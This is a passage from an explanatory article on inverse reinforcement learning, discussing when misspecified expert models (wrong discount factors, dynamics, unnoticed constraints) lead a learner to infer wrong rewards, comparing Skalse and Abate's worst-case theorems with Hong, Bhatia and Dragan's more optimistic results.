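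Using the robot's discount factor to compare the rewards doesn't solve the problem. The learner could have chosen a reward of −895 for entering the corridor, 1,000 for leaving it and 0 for the direct route. With a discount factor of 0.9, this favours the corridor by 5, which is consistent with the data, but with a discount factor of 0.89 it favours the direct route by 5.

The example needs rewards hundreds of times larger than the preference they produce. When the discount factors differ by 0.01, a potential of $x$ in the corridor changes the comparison by only $0.01x$, so reversing a preference of 5 requires a potential of more than 500. A learner that favours small rewards would not infer such large ones, but it would still be wrong if the true reward contained them.

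The theorem on dynamics covers any model whose output doesn't change when reward is redistributed among next states, and again rules out any guarantee below 0.5. It applies even if the learner is wrong about the effects of only one action in one state. Suppose a treatment works for 60% of patients, but the learner assumes it works for 50%. Doctors value a recovery at 10 and a failure at −10, and the alternative is worth 0, so they prefer the treatment by $6-4=2$. With a 50% success rate, the learner can match this value with any rewards for recovery and failure that average 2. It could choose 12 and −8, which is sensible, or −18 and 22, which would mean that the doctors want the treatment to fail. At the true success rate, the second pair makes the treatment worth −2, which is less than the alternative.

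Both theorems assume that the learner considers every possible reward. A learner that knows recovery is better than failure would reject −18 and 22 immediately.

### Which oversights the theorems cover

Skalse and Abate exclude constrained environments, even in their longer treatment. But their condition applies to an unnoticed soft limit, because an expert under such a limit behaves like an unconstrained expert whose reward includes a penalty. The function $t$ subtracts that penalty.

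An unnoticed cap on B at 75% changes only the size of the inferred gap, so the error on this measure is 0. An unnoticed cap on A at 25% can make doctors who prefer A seem to prefer B, and the error is then 1. The same data can therefore come from an oversight that causes no error on this measure or from one that causes the largest possible error.

Changing the learner's model can't fix the second case, because under the cap on A, doctors who prefer A by 2 behave exactly like doctors who prefer B by 1. Skalse and Abate prove that if the expert's real rule produces the same behaviour for two rewards that rank policies differently, no assumed model can guarantee the right ranking.

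The airport records also meet the condition, because trackers that fail in the tunnel add a constant to the apparent gap. Drivers who mildly prefer road A can therefore seem to prefer road B.

How far a hard constraint distorts the inferred reward depends on how the expert responds to it. A closed road amounts to different dynamics if turning into it leaves the taxi where it was. If drivers sometimes try the turn and the record includes those attempts, the theorem on dynamics applies directly. But a driver who knows that the road is closed will never try, and the maximum-entropy model can't produce a probability of zero. The model then automatically fails the definition of robustness, whatever the size of the error in the reward. Skalse and Abate expect that most sensible algorithms would treat the missing action as a rare one, in which case the theorem on dynamics applies only by analogy.

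The theorems generally apply to delays only by analogy too, because they assume that the expert's choices depend on the current state alone. A remote operator may act differently in the same true state if the screen shows different images. If the learner uses augmented states, the assumption holds again, and the theorems apply to any error the learner makes about the dynamics.

Unrecorded variables fall outside the theorems for another reason. The theorems assume that the true reward is among those the learner considers, but the doctors' reward depends on blood pressure, which wasn't recorded, and the learner considers only rewards that use recorded variables. The learner can still get the ranking wrong, as it did when B was better for most patients but much worse for the rest, but that doesn't follow from these results.

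### When the model is nearly right

The theorems describe worst cases, so a model counts as non-robust if it misleads the learner about a single reward, even if it works well for almost all others. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) also find that small, deliberately chosen biases in behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the reward. But they are more hopeful overall, because under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. A more accurate model therefore helps the learner infer the reward. They checked their theory in control tasks with simulated and human data.

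Skalse and Abate object to Hong and colleagues' assumptions. One is that a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true because of potential shaping. Many of the results also require a technical condition called strong log-concavity, and Hong and colleagues leave open whether it usually holds. Skalse and Abate also criticise Hong and colleagues' use of Euclidean distance.

The choice of distance explains part of the disagreement, as the two-treatment case shows. If the reward for A is fixed at 0, only one reward fits. When the true share of B is 75%, an estimate that is 1 percentage point too high changes the gap between the two rewards by about 0.05. When the true share is 99%, an estimate that is 1 point too low changes it by 0.70. Euclidean distance is therefore most sensitive when experts are almost certain of their choice. The STARC distance is unaffected by either error, but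 it jumps to 1 if the true share is 49.5% and the estimate is 50.5%, although the gap changes by only 0.04. The main concern is therefore experts who almost always make the same choice if the learner will predict behaviour, but nearly indifferent experts if it will act on the reward.

*Human irrationality* (2021) compared a learner that knew how each simulated person was irrational with one that always assumed a Boltzmann-rational person, using random decision problems and a driving task. Using the wrong model did far more harm than the differences between the kinds of irrationality. In one example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward without noticing another one further away. The learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one. The Boltzmann-rational model is badly wrong for such a person,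 so the comparison doesn't test models that are nearly right.

Learning the model of the expert from the same data may not solve the problem. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a learner which prefers the simplest combination of reward and model can always end up with a useless one. For wrong dynamics, Skalse and Abate point to an algorithm by Luca Viano and colleagues designed to reduce the damage.

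A learner can also restrict the rewards it considers. For example, if it knows that only one transition earns a reward, a wrong discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal. In the treatment data, outside evidence that the doctors prefer B would rule out the worst case of the cap on A, leaving only the size of the gap in doubt. The restriction helps only if the true reward is still among those the learner considers.
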